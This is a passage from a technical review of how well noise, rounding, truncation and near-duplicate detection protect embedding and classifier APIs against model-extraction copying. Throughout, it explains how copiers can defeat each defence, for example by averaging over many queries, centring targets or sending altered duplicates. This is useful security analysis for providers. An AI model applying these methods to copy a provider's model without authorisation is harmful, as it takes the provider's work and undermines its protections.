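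This also gives customers a reason to become copiers. Someone who is unhappy with 7.9% errors could train a copy and get 2.4%.

Some customers would not notice the noise. If the means of two classes differ by half a unit in each of 512 coordinates, they are $0.5\sqrt{512}$, or about 11.3, apart, while the noise along the line between them has a standard deviation of only 1. A customer separating these classes makes almost no errors with or without the noise. Noise mostly hurts customers whose classes lie close together, or who search for the nearest of many similar documents.

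This simplified model assumes that the surrogate's features are rich enough to reproduce the encoder exactly, that everyone knows the best cut-off, and that the copy's leftover error behaves like fresh noise. In reality, the copy makes the same error each time it sees the same image.

### What changes with deep networks

This model differs most from real copying in $p$. A deep surrogate learns its own features, and it may have 11 million weights but only 50,000 queries to learn from. The formula doesn't work with $p$ at 11 million, because it needs more queries than weights. Deep networks often learn well anyway, as if $p$ were much smaller, but there is no simple way to calculate that effective $p$ in advance. The argument's qualitative conclusion is therefore more likely to hold for deep networks than the 0.14 figure is.

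A large network can also memorise its training set, noise included, and it is unclear how much this hurts its results on new images. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) found that large, deep image classifiers reached their best test results after fitting even the wrong labels in their training data, so stopping the training early brought no visible benefit. Theoretical work on shallow networks had found the opposite. But the wrong labels may still have done damage throughout training, which stopping early wouldn't have prevented. *Deep lifts* (2026) considers networks that predict numbers, which is closer to copying an encoder. When a constant share of the training values is corrupt, its bound on the error doesn't shrink to zero however many examples there are. In experiments with networks that fit their noise, the error typically levels off above zero too. If surrogate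 encoders behave this way, a copy would keep some of the provider's noise even after a huge number of queries.

A copier can limit this by setting aside some purchased vectors and checking the surrogate against them during training. These vectors are noisy too, but the noise adds the same constant to every surrogate's expected score, so with enough vectors the copier can still tell which version is closest to the clean encoder.

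Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, measured the effect with deep networks, though on a classifier's scores rather than embeddings. They added Gaussian noise to the raw scores of an image classifier that recognizes 100 kinds of object, and the noise cut its accuracy from 64.0% to 47.2%. The copier sent each of 25,000 images once and trained three different networks on the replies.

| | Without noise | With noise |
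|---|---|---|
| The service itself | 64.0% | 47.2% |
| Copy, ResNet-56 | 59.7% | 49.3% |
| Copy, ResNet-110 (same design as the service) | 61.0% | 50.2% |
| Copy, VGG-16 | 60.1% | 51.5% |

All three copies were more accurate than the noisy service that trained them, as predicted. But they still lost 9 to 11 points of accuracy, much more than in the worked example. Wang and colleagues calculate that learning across many images undid about 40% of the drop in accuracy. A provider could reasonably call this a success against copying, but its customers would have lost 17 points.

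Their test with language models went better for the provider. The service answered multiple-choice questions with 72.0% accuracy, and the copier used 12,042 of its replies to improve three smaller models. Without noise, the two stronger models gained 3.1 and 3.6 percentage points. With noise that cut the service's accuracy to 53.1%, both ended slightly below where they began. However, these two models had started at 59.0% and 64.2%, so a customer could have got more accurate answers by downloading either one than by using the noisy service.

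### Off-centre noise and other losses

The derivation requires noise that averages zero. If the noise averages 10 on every coordinate, the surrogate learns $f(x)+10$. In theory this offset harms neither the copier nor the customers, because it adds the same amount to a class's score for every image and the classifier's constants can cancel it. But on real encoders, Dziedzic and colleagues found that noise centred on 10 hurt the copier more than noise centred on zero.

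If the average shift varies from image to image, the copier can't remove it by averaging, and the copy learns the shifted vectors. But customers get the shifted vectors too, so a good copy is again as useful as the service.

Noise can also lose its zero average by accident. Lehtinen and colleagues mention clipping, in which a system cuts off values outside an allowed range, which removes some of the noise on one side only. Noise may also have lost its zero average in the Caliber experiment. It averaged zero on the raw scores, but the copier trained on probabilities computed from those scores. That conversion isn't linear, so the noise no longer averaged zero afterwards. This could explain part of the 9 to 11 points that the copies lost, though Wang and colleagues didn't test it.

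Rescaling does less harm. If a service adds equally strong noise in every direction and then rescales each vector to length one, the average of the possible replies is shorter than the true vector but points the same way. A copier who cares only about direction, as Tamber and colleagues did with their text encoders, therefore loses nothing on average.

The derivation also depends on squared error, which is minimised by the mean. Absolute error is minimised by the median, which equals the mean for bell-curve noise but not for lopsided noise. A contrastive loss puts the noisy vectors inside exponentials, where the noise doesn't separate into a harmless constant, so there is no equally simple guarantee. But the copier can choose a loss to suit the noise. Lehtinen and colleagues replaced random pixels with random colours, a kind of noise for which squared error gives greyish results. Absolute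 error worked well as long as fewer than half the pixels were wrong, and a loss that targets the most common value showed little bias even with 90% wrong. A copier might switch losses in the same way if a provider overwrote random coordinates with junk.

### Repeated queries and fixed noise

The most obvious way to reduce the noise is to send the same image several times and average the replies. With $M$ replies the variance falls to $\sigma^2/M$, so four queries halve the standard deviation and a hundred cut it to a tenth.

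Wang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method of reducing the noise needs fewer queries than simple averaging. They measure the noise as $v = \sigma^2/S^2$, where $S$ is the typical gap between a classifier's two highest raw scores. To reduce it to $v_{\text{use}}$ for a particular input, a copier needs at least $v/v_{\text{use}}$ queries on that input, and averaging needs no more than that.

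They also prove that as $\sigma$ grows, the probability that an input's top class stays the same falls steadily from 1 towards $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For two classes whose raw scores differ by $g$, this probability is $\Phi\left(g/(\sqrt{2}\sigma)\right)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. If $\sigma$ equals the gap $g$, the top class stays the same 76% of the time. A classifier provider can therefore calculate beforehand how much noise gives a chosen level of agreement, but an encoder provider can't, because the gaps are between scores from its customers' own classifiers.

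To block averaging, the provider can compute the noise from the image and a secret key. The same image then always gets the same noise, so averaging repeated queries doesn't remove it. In the Caliber experiment, with fresh noise for each query, the copy's accuracy rose from 50.0% with one query per image to 54.3% with two, 56.9% with four, 59.2% with eight and 60.4% with sixteen, almost the 60.5% it reached without noise. With fixed noise, sixteen queries per image gave 50.3%.

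Someone copying an encoder doesn't need to repeat queries to overcome noise. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) studied services that return a label and sometimes flip it at random, where a copier can ask several times and take the majority answer. For one small classifier with 64 features, flipping 40% of the labels raised the number of queries needed to copy it from 900 to 36,546, and the cost from $0.09 to $3.65. They note that when the service returns numbers, the learning methods tolerate noise naturally and repeated queries aren't necessary.

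In the linear model, the noise left in the copy depends on the total number of replies, so sending 50,000 different images reduces it about as much as sending 10,000 images five times each. Using different images also exposes the copy to more of the encoder's behavior. With a fixed total of 2,000 noisy pictures, Lehtinen and colleagues got better results from two versions each of 1,000 scenes than from twenty versions each of 100 scenes.

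Adding the same noise every time an image is submitted doesn't prevent this, because the noise still varies unpredictably between images and averages out across them, as in the derivation. Repeating 25,000 images sixteen times takes 400,000 queries, and Wang and colleagues didn't test what a copier could do with 400,000 different images.

If the provider computes the noise from the exact image file, changing one pixel produces new noise. A contrastively trained encoder gives almost the same vector when an image is flipped or turned grey, so a copier can send several altered versions of one image and average the returned vectors, which differ mainly in their noise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates defeat fixed noise in this way. The provider could give similar images the same noise, but the surrogate can learn noise that depends on an image's content, and so become as good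 as the service.

Census statistics offer a precedent. TableBuilder, an online tool of the Australian Bureau of Statistics, adds a small random number to each count and uses the same number whenever two queries cover the same people. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, got around this by building different queries with the same true answer, for instance by asking for a total in parts and splitting it differently each time. On artificial data with noise of up to 2 in either direction, they recovered the exact counts for a column with over 100 values, using 400 queries per value. They conclude that the soundest remedy is to add more noise as the number of queries grows. An encoder service could do that, but the legitimate customers who send the most queries would get the noisiest vectors.

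Wang and colleagues' bound covers the recovery of one input's clean scores from repeated queries on that input, while a copier learns from many inputs at once. They intend the noise for accounts that a detector has already flagged, and describe it as a way to make copying more expensive, not to prevent it. Their experiment measured the sixteenfold cost for one kind of attack. They say that finding a lower bound on the number of queries needed to copy a whole model is an open problem, so a provider who adds noise, fixed or fresh, can't yet calculate how many queries a copier will have to buy.

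## What happened when noise was added to real encoders' outputs?

In most experiments on real encoders, random noise hurt customers about as much as it hurt the copier, or more, which fits the averaging argument. But there are only a few of these experiments, nearly all used small image encoders, and results for the largest encoder were mixed.

### A small encoder and 9,000 queries

Dziedzic and colleagues added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the vectors of a small image encoder. In their test, a customer trained a two-layer network on the noisy vectors to sort CIFAR10 images into ten classes. A copier bought noisy vectors for 9,000 CIFAR10 images, trained a surrogate encoder on them with squared error, and added a final layer for the same ten classes. They ran the test once with noise averaging zero and once with noise averaging 10 on every coordinate.

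| Standard deviation of the noise | Customer, average 0 | Copy, average 0 | Customer, average 10 | Copy, average 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 66.7% | 66.3% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 63.9% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 56.9% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 66.5% | 67.9% | 56.8% |
| 3 | 65.0% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 56.9% |
| 4 | 63.1% | 63.4% | 62.2% | 55.8% |

Noise centred on zero gave no protection against copying, because it hurt the customer about as much as the copier. At $\sigma = 4$ the customer had lost 3.6 points and the copier 2.9, and the two were within a point of each other at every noise strength.

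Most of the smaller differences in these columns probably mean nothing. The customer's accuracy fell by 2.8 points at $\sigma = 1$, but at $\sigma = 2$ it was higher than with no noise. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that noise can act as a regulariser, which keeps a classifier from fitting the quirks of its training data. That could explain a gain at $\sigma = 2$, but not why half as much noise lowered accuracy. More likely, accuracy varies by two or three points between training runs. The tables give no error bars, so there is no way to check.

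The choice of images adds to the doubt. The copier queried the encoder with 9,000 of the 10,000 images in CIFAR10's test set. If Dziedzic and colleagues measured accuracy on the whole test set, the surrogate had already trained on most of those images, though without their labels. If they used only the remaining 1,000, sampling error alone would be about 1.5 points for each figure.

### Noise that averages 10

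Noise centred on 10 looks much better for the provider. At $\sigma = 1$, the copier lost 9.4 points and the customer only 1.4. The copier lost just 1.1 points more when the noise was four times as strong, so the damage seems to come almost entirely from the constant offset of 10, not the randomness. A run with only the offset could have confirmed this, but the tables don't include one.

Since a constant offset is harmless in theory, the trouble may be how long the surrogate takes to learn it. Dziedzic and colleagues trained their surrogates with Adam, a standard optimiser that usually moves each parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. At their starting rate of 0.0001, a parameter needs about 100,000 steps to get from 0 to 10. One pass through 9,000 images in batches of 64 takes 141 steps, so this would take about 700 passes. It would be faster if parameters in several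 layers changed together to produce the offset, but the surrogate could still spend much of its training learning it. Dziedzic and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

Whatever the cause, the copier can easily remove the offset. Write each returned vector as $y_i = f(x_i) + 10 + n_i$, where $n_i$ is noise that averages zero. The copier averages all the returned vectors to get $\bar{y} = \bar{f} + 10 + \bar{n}$ and subtracts the result from each one:

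$$y_i - \bar{y} = \big(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\big) + (n_i - \bar{n})$$

The 10 cancels. With 9,000 replies and $\sigma = 1$, the term $\bar{n}$ has a standard deviation of only about 0.01 on each coordinate. Subtracting $\bar{f}$, the average clean vector, just shifts every vector by the same amount. The remaining noise is centred on zero, and at this strength such noise lowered the copier's score by 1.5 points instead of 9.4.

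Keeping the offset secret or choosing a different one for each coordinate wouldn't help the provider, because the copier doesn't need to know the offset in advance. Many people who train networks to predict numbers routinely centre their targets, and would remove the offset without noticing it was a defence. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge testing only a copier who doesn't adapt.

Their summary makes noise look like a better defence than their tables do. They report that noise lowered the copy's performance by up to 10% and the customers' by around 1% to 2%. The 10% figure applies only to noise centred on 10, since zero-centred noise never lowered the copy's performance by more than 2.9 points. The 1% to 2% figure fits noise centred on 10 at $\sigma = 1$, but at $\sigma = 3$ and $\sigma = 4$ the customers' performance fell by 3.1 and 4.9 points.

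### Scrambling only near-duplicates

Dziedzic and colleagues also tested a defense that leaves most vectors unchanged and replaces them only when a query looks suspicious. Some contrastive copiers send the service two altered versions of each image. The provider can check for this by comparing each new query with the customer's earlier ones. If two are too similar, the service returns random numbers that average 1,000 instead of the vector. The copier can't recover the vector by subtracting the average, because the reply contains no information about the image.

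This lowered the copier's accuracy from 53.1% to 41.2% and the customer's from 66.9% to 65.4%, a much better trade-off than zero-centred noise gave. A second version, which measured similarity by straight-line distance instead of by angle, lowered the copier's accuracy from 52.2% to 44.9% and the customer's by the same 1.5 points.

However, the copier in this test did badly even without the defence. Sending two altered versions of each image gave 53.1%, while the squared-error copier, who sent each image once, reached 66.3% in the earlier test. A copier facing this defence can switch to the simpler method, which doesn't trigger it, and get a better copy. The attack by Liu and colleagues also avoids the defence, because their copier buys one vector per image and makes the altered versions locally.

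The detector also makes many mistakes. It works best on the output of the projection head, a small network that trainers attach to an encoder during contrastive training and usually discard afterwards. The table shows the detector's error rates at three thresholds when it measures similarity by angle.

| Similarity needed to raise an alarm | Unrelated images wrongly flagged | Altered versions missed |
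|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 31.4% | 9.4% |
| 0.50 | 15.5% | 21.3% |
| 0.55 | 7.0% | 34.1% |

With straight-line distance, the most cautious setting wrongly flagged 4.7% of unrelated images and missed 53.1% of the altered versions. When an image is wrongly flagged, the customer gets a useless output for it. False alarms would probably become more common over time, because the service has to compare each new image with a growing history. Some customers have good reasons to send near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames of a video or several photographs of one product. A copier can also send the two versions from different accounts, which would force the provider to search for matches across all its customers.

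### Noise that makes the service useless

Sha and colleagues used much more damaging noise, centred on zero. Their encoder was ResNet18, a small network, trained on CIFAR10. The customer used it to classify photographs from STL10, which also has ten classes, and the copier ran the contrastive attack with STL10 photographs. Without noise, the customer's accuracy was 73.4% and the copy's was 72.9%. At a noise level of 10, the customer's accuracy fell to 9.8% and the copy's to 41.0%.

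Guessing among ten classes gives about 10% accuracy, so each noisy vector was useless to the customer on its own. The copier trained a surrogate on equally noisy vectors, and it was four times as accurate as the service. This is the clearest sign on a real encoder that a copier can average noise away. It is a little surprising, because the simple proof covers squared error and not the contrastive loss used here.

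The copy still lost 32 points, about half of its lead over guessing, but no provider would sell an encoder that does no better than chance. A defence would have to work at a much lower noise level, where customers lose only a point or two of accuracy. Sha and colleagues conclude that adding noise can't produce a good trade-off between the customers' accuracy and the copy's.

*Refine, Discriminate and Align* (2023) found the same pattern with a CIFAR10 encoder and a different attack. Zero-centred noise reduced the copy's accuracy, but it reduced customers' accuracy more. The copier sends ten crops of each image and combines the ten vectors into a single training target. If it simply averages them, the standard deviation of the noise falls to about a third before training starts.

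### A larger encoder with mixed results

Dubiński and colleagues tested fixed-strength noise as a baseline for their own defence. They used a ResNet50 encoder that was trained on ImageNet and returns 2,048 numbers. The copier sent it 50,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a copy with a contrastive loss. The table compares the results without noise and with noise at $\sigma = 10$.

| Downstream task | Customer, no noise | Customer, with noise | Copy, no noise | Copy, with noise |
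|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 90.4% | 65.1% | 65.2% | 36.3% |
| STL10 | 95.1% | 76.4% | 64.9% | 32.6% |
| House numbers | 75.5% | 33.2% | 63.1% | 20.6% |
| Clothing | 91.2% | 65.8% | 88.5% | 74.9% |

Dubiński and colleagues conclude that fixed noise harms customers and copiers equally. This is about right on average over the four tasks, with customers losing 28 points and the copy 29, but the results differ a lot between tasks. On clothing, the copy lost about half as much as the customer and ended up better than the service, as expected from the averaging argument. On STL10, the copy lost 32 points and the customer 19. A provider could fairly cite this as the best published result for random noise on an encoder.

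The effect of noise probably depends on the copier's choice of loss, though. In an earlier experiment, Dziedzic and colleagues copied what appears to be the same public encoder, also with 50,000 ImageNet photographs, but using squared error and no noise. Their copy scored 51.0% on CIFAR10, 49.5% on STL10, 39.7% on house numbers and 84.7% on clothing. On all four tasks, it did worse than the contrastive copy made without noise but better than the one made with noise. If squared error resists noise as well as the theory suggests, a copier facing heavy noise could switch to it and undo much of the damage, though nobody seems to have tried this.

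Even the STL10 result wouldn't help the service, because few customers would accept a drop in accuracy from 95% to 76%. At the other noise level in the comparison, $\sigma = 0.1$, neither the customers nor the copies lost as much as a point. On CIFAR10, the customer got 90.2% and the copy 64.9%. If a noise level exists at which customers lose two points and the copier loses ten, it lies in the hundredfold range between these two settings, where the comparison has no results.

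The paper also contradicts itself about the strength of the noise. In the section on tuning their defence, Dubiński and colleagues state that accuracy on all four tasks falls to 10% at a $\sigma$ of roughly 0.5. Yet in the comparison, the CIFAR10 customer still gets 65.1% accuracy at $\sigma = 10$. The two figures can't both be right on the same scale, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The comparison between customer and copier is still useful if both received the same noise, but "$\sigma = 10$" is best read as a large, unspecified amount of noise.

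### The same σ can be harmless or fatal

Even without that contradiction, the noise levels in these studies can't be compared directly. A $\sigma$ of 4 lowered the customer's accuracy by a few points in Dziedzic and colleagues' study, while a $\sigma$ of 10 reduced the customer to guessing in Sha and colleagues' study. The effect of noise depends on its size relative to the vectors, whose length varies enormously between encoders. When Dubiński and colleagues moved their defence to a second encoder, DINO, they had to multiply the noise setting by 1,000 because DINO's vectors were about 1,000 times as long.

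Commercial text embeddings have small coordinates. According to Tamber and colleagues, both services they copied return vectors of length one. The OpenAI model's vectors have 3,072 coordinates, so a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, which made no difference on the ImageNet encoder, would have a total length of about $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or 5.5, more than five times the length of the vector.

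A provider therefore can't take a noise level from a paper and apply it to another encoder. The *Caliber* paper criticises earlier classifier defences for a similar reason: someone has to set their strength by hand for each model. It instead scales the noise to the gap between a classifier's top two scores. That method can't be used for embeddings, but dividing $\sigma$ by the typical size of a coordinate would at least make the published results easier to compare.

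### How far to trust these results

The studies consistently show that random noise doesn't protect an encoder without making its outputs less useful to customers. Their estimates of the size of these effects are much less reliable. Except for the ImageNet encoder, the networks are small, and Dziedzic and colleagues and Sha and colleagues each tested noise on a single downstream task. All the tasks are image classification with ten classes, where a noisy vector can be quite far from the original and still be classified correctly.

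Repeated runs are also scarce. Dubiński and colleagues give error margins, but some are implausibly small for repeated copying. They report the noisy copy's accuracy on clothing as 74.94%, plus or minus 0.02 percentage points, which is two images in a test set of 10,000. The margins almost certainly come from retraining the small downstream classifier on one copy, so they leave out most of the random variation in training the copy itself.

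*BESA* (2025), which is mainly about learning to remove perturbations, averages ten runs of each attack. With noise of variance 0.2, its copies reached between 75.4% and 91.3% accuracy on handwritten digits, depending on which of three attacks the copier used. This large spread suggests that a defence tested against one attack may perform quite differently against another. But the table doesn't give customers' accuracy or the copies' accuracy without noise, so it doesn't show how much the noise itself changed either one.

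Outside image recognition, a little evidence comes from graph encoders, which return a vector for each node of a network, such as each paper in a citation network. *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports that adding noise to these vectors barely changed the copy's accuracy in what it calls a preliminary test. *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) found that copies remained useful even under strong noise. It also says that noise makes the service worse for legitimate users, but cites earlier work for this instead of measuring it.

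The main experiments also don't test the averaging argument's most important prediction, that a copier can overcome noise by buying more vectors. Dziedzic and colleagues used 9,000 queries at every noise level, and Dubiński and colleagues used 50,000, so neither team varied the number of queries at a fixed noise level.

### No tests on text encoders

No published experiment seems to have tested whether random noise protects a text encoder from copying, or how a search tool performs when the copier and the customer both get noisy vectors. This is a serious gap because search is important to the companies that sell embeddings.

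The closest studies deal with other defences or other threats. In *Sentence Embedding Encoders are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend* (2023), Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues copied sentence encoders with as few as one query for every 40 examples in the original's training data, and they proposed a watermark as a defence. Tamber and colleagues advise providers to start from a base model that outsiders can't guess and to keep its details private. They suspect that Cohere's model was easier to copy than OpenAI's because it was built on BERT, a public language model that they also used for their surrogates. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) studies noise on text embeddings, but as a way to stop someone from reconstructing the text behind a vector.

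More recent work hasn't filled the gap. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) still describes access to the interface as enough to copy a commercial text encoder. Liu, Zhao and Xu (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compare ten defences against six attacks under matched conditions, and include copiers who reword the replies before training to get around a defence. Their benchmark covers only language models that return text, but a similar one would be useful for encoders.

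Tamber and colleagues trained on about 8.7 million vectors, nearly 1,000 times the 9,000 used by the copier in the CIFAR10 noise test. In the linear model, the noise left in a copy is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries. This suggests that a copier with 8.7 million noisy vectors would keep about one thirty-first as much noise as one with 9,000, if the surrogates were equally complex. A search customer doesn't get this benefit and has to match noisy queries against noisy document vectors.

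## Why does rounding or truncating the vectors remove so little?

Rounding adds an error to every coordinate, as random noise does, but the error is usually tiny. When it is large enough to matter, it tends to hurt customers more than the copier. Top-k truncation, which keeps the largest coordinates and sets the rest to zero, has mostly had the same result. Several companies sell rounded and shortened embeddings as ordinary products because customers can search with them almost as well as with the originals.

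### The size of a rounding error

A service that rounds to two decimals moves each coordinate to the nearest multiple of 0.01. Call this step $\Delta$. The error is at most half a step in either direction, and if the step is small beside the coordinates, every value in that range is about equally likely. The variance of the error is then

$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} e^2\,de = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}$$

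At two decimals, this equals the variance of random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0029.

Take a text embedding of 768 numbers whose length is one. A typical coordinate has a size of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. Rounding to two decimals makes 768 small errors, which together form an error vector of length

$$\sqrt{768 \times \frac{0.01^2}{12}} \approx 0.08$$

This error points in a roughly random direction, so it is nearly at right angles to the embedding. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine similarity between the original and rounded vectors is about $1/\sqrt{1+0.08^2}$, or 0.997.

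Rounding the same vector to one decimal does far more damage. The step is 0.1, nearly three times the typical coordinate, and any coordinate smaller than 0.05 in size becomes zero. If the coordinates follow a bell curve, about five in six become zero. The remaining 127 or so become 0.1 or −0.1, and the cosine similarity with the original falls to about 0.75. MongoDB, which owns the embedding provider Voyage AI, shows eight coordinates of an embedding in its documentation, with sizes from 0.0003 to 0.0850. Rounding them to one decimal would turn six into zeros and the other two into −0.1.

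But one decimal is harmless if the coordinates are large. What matters is the step relative to the typical coordinate size $s$, and for small steps the cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\Delta^2/(12s^2)}}$$

| Typical coordinate size | Example | Similarity at two decimals | Similarity at one decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any vector with large coordinates | above 0.9999 | 0.9996 |
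| 0.036 | 768 numbers, length one | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| 0.018 | 3,072 numbers, length one | 0.987 | 0.23 |

The 0.75 and 0.23 come directly from the bell curve, because the formula is inaccurate when the step is much larger than the coordinates. The last row has the same number of dimensions as the OpenAI model that Tamber and colleagues copied. At one decimal, only about 17 of that model's 3,072 coordinates would round to something other than zero. A provider therefore can't take "round to one decimal" from a paper, just as it can't take a noise level from one.

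Companies that sell rounded embeddings avoid this by fitting the step to the data. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) describes the usual 8-bit method, which finds the smallest and largest value of each coordinate in a collection of documents and divides that range into 255 equal steps. If the range spans eight standard deviations, a step is about 0.03 standard deviations and the similarity stays above 0.9999.

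Using one rounding step for all the coordinates is riskier. According to *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026), BERT-family encoders have a single coordinate that accounts for over 5% of the squared length of every embedding. If the range is stretched to fit that coordinate, the step becomes up to four times coarser than the other 1,023 need. Clipping the outsized value before rounding avoids this.

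### Three encoders at one, two and three decimals

Liu and colleagues tested rounding on three small image encoders they had trained on STL10, Food101 and CIFAR10. Each encoder returned a vector of 512 numbers. The copier bought rounded vectors for between 2,500 and 5,250 ImageNet photographs, and the customer trained and ran a traffic-sign classifier on rounded vectors. The table shows the accuracy of the customer's classifier and of one built on the copied encoder.

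| Decimals kept | CIFAR10 customer | CIFAR10 copy | Food101 customer | Food101 copy | STL10 customer | STL10 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.67% | 79.43% | 79.69% | 78.12% | 74.97% | 74.57% |
| 3 | 80.82% | 78.59% | 79.43% | 78.83% | 75.23% | 76.47% |
| 2 | 80.50% | 79.08% | 79.28% | 78.08% | 74.62% | 75.69% |
| 1 | 72.87% | 77.05% | 70.13% | 78.73% | 66.25% | 75.10% |

Rounding to two or three decimals made almost no difference to customers or to the copies. Rounding to one decimal lowered customers' scores by 8 to 10 points, while two of the three copies scored slightly higher than they had without rounding and the third lost 2.4 points. At that precision, all three copies outscored the service by 4 to 9 points.

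In the three-decimal row, the STL10 copy gained 1.9 points. Rounding is unlikely to improve a copy, so the gain probably arose because training a surrogate twice gives slightly different results. It is therefore a rough guide to how much these figures vary by chance. Most of the copies' changes at one decimal are about that size, but the customers' losses are much too large to be explained by chance differences in training.

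Liu and colleagues comment that neither the customers' accuracy nor the copy's is sensitive to the number of decimals. That is true at two and three decimals, but at one decimal the customers' accuracy falls. Their figures are stronger evidence against rounding than their comment suggests, because rounding to one decimal would have damaged the provider's own product and left the copy intact.

Sha and colleagues also tried rounding, with the same encoder and customer task as in their noise test, and report that it had only a limited effect on either the customer or the copy. The customers' results in the two studies may have differed simply because the encoders' coordinates differed in size. Rounding had also done little to protect classifier services, since copies trained on scores with two decimals were nearly as good as copies trained on full scores.

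### How a copy gets ahead of a rounded service

The averaging argument for random noise doesn't directly apply to rounding, because a rounding error, unlike random noise, depends entirely on the image. If a coordinate of 0.03 is rounded to 0, it will be rounded to 0 every time, so repeating the query won't help. In theory, the surrogate with the lowest squared error would reproduce the rounded vectors exactly and be no better than the service.

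A real surrogate is unlikely to reach that point, which helps the copier. When values are rounded to one decimal place, the returned value jumps from 0 to 0.1 as the true coordinate passes 0.05. A network trained on a few thousand images can't locate that jump precisely, so it learns a gradual slope.

Suppose the surrogate can estimate a coordinate only to within a standard deviation of 0.03. Among the images for which its estimate is 0.03, about a quarter have a true value above 0.05, and the service returns 0.1 for those. It returns 0 for nearly all the others. Training with squared error moves the surrogate's output towards the average of these replies, which is about 0.025. For images with an estimate of 0.01, the average is about 0.007. The service returns 0 for a coordinate of 0.03 and for one of 0.01, but the surrogate gives them different values, both fairly close to the truth. Audio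 engineers use this effect deliberately in a technique called dithering, in which they add a little noise to a signal before rounding it so that quiet sounds are preserved on average.

The customer's classifier can't recover the detail in this way. If 0.03 and 0.01 have both become 0, it can't use that coordinate to tell them apart.

Liu and colleagues didn't investigate why their copies did better, so dithering is only a likely explanation. A copy can also beat the original for reasons unrelated to rounding. On house numbers, copies made without any defence outscored the three original encoders by 15 to 17 points, perhaps because the copier's ImageNet photographs resembled house numbers more than the original training images did. But on traffic signs, the copies made without a defence were slightly worse than the originals, so a general advantage of the copies can't explain their lead at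 one decimal.

A copier who knows the rounding rule could probably do better still. Squared error penalises a surrogate that outputs 0.03 when the service returned 0, even though 0.03 may be the true value before rounding. The copier could instead penalise only outputs that would round to the wrong value. Statisticians fit models to rounded data in a similar way, but nobody seems to have tried it on encoders.

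### Keeping only the largest coordinates

Top-k truncation resembles very coarse rounding because both set small coordinates to zero. Rounding the 768-number embedding to one decimal left about 127 coordinates nonzero. Truncation that kept those 127 at their exact values would raise the similarity to the original embedding only from 0.75 to about 0.77.

Liu and colleagues tested truncation on the same three encoders, again with traffic signs.

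| Coordinates kept | CIFAR10 customer | CIFAR10 copy | Food101 customer | Food101 copy | STL10 customer | STL10 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (all) | 80.67% | 79.43% | 79.69% | 78.12% | 74.97% | 74.57% |
| 200 | 80.62% | 78.86% | 79.32% | 78.27% | 74.97% | 75.10% |
| 100 | 78.07% | 78.66% | 76.35% | 78.29% | 72.85% | 74.87% |
| 50 | 72.57% | 74.48% | 69.35% | 77.14% | 67.93% | 72.68% |
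| 30 | 68.24% | 69.49% | 62.91% | 75.84% | 60.99% | 69.77% |
| 10 | 56.59% | 61.39% | 47.40% | 61.30% | 48.67% | 63.44% |
| 5 | 47.77% | 51.59% | 36.36% | 28.16% | 41.06% | 47.76% |
| 1 | 26.28% | 21.06% | 16.65% | 17.58% | 18.59% | 17.58% |

Deleting 312 of the 512 coordinates lowered customers' accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Encoders of this design produce each coordinate by averaging the outputs of ReLU neurons, so no coordinate can be negative, and many are probably close to zero for any given image. When fewer than 100 coordinates were kept, accuracy fell quickly for customers and more slowly for the copies. With ten coordinates, the customer of the STL10 encoder classified 48.67% of signs correctly, while the copy trained on those replies classified 63.44% correctly.

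When the service cuts a vector from 512 coordinates to ten, it also reveals which ten it kept. There are about $3 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose them, so the choice alone can hold up to 68 bits, about 20 times as much as a ten-class label, before counting the values.

Dithering can work with truncation too. If a coordinate is the tenth largest for one photograph and the eleventh for a similar one, a service that keeps only the ten largest returns its value for the first photograph and zero for the second. A surrogate that can't predict exactly when this happens learns a value in between, so it outputs small values where the service returns only zeros.

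The Food101 encoder is the clearest exception. With five coordinates kept, the copy scored 28.16% and the customer 36.36%, so truncation hurt the copier more. With one coordinate kept, two of the three copies also did worse than the service, possibly because a copy can get a low loss by outputting values near zero for every image when nearly every target is zero. None of these settings would help a provider, because no one would pay for a service that misreads two signs in three.

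Truncating the CIFAR10 encoder's vectors to 30 coordinates removes the benefit of copying. The copy scored 69.49%, slightly below the 71.40% that the copier could reach by training on the same photographs without the service. But the customer's score fell to 68.24%, so the customer would also have done better to train an encoder on those photographs. Rounding to one decimal did not remove the benefit, since the CIFAR10 copy still scored 77.05%.

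Sha and colleagues similarly found that truncation reduced their copy's accuracy more than any other defence they tested, but also made the service much less useful to customers.

Liu and colleagues tested rounding and truncation only on one downstream task and encoders with 512 outputs. On easier tasks, customers might tolerate much coarser vectors. The evidence from search tools is more recent and covers many more encoders, but it covers only the effect on customers.

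### Compressed embeddings as a product

A company that stores one embedding for each of its hundred million documents needs about 410 gigabytes if each embedding has 1,024 32-bit numbers. Rounding each number to 8 bits reduces this to a quarter, and keeping one bit per number reduces it to 1/32. According to Voyage AI's *Flexible Dimensions and Quantization*, customers can choose either version, and the one-bit version turns positive values into 1 and all others into 0.

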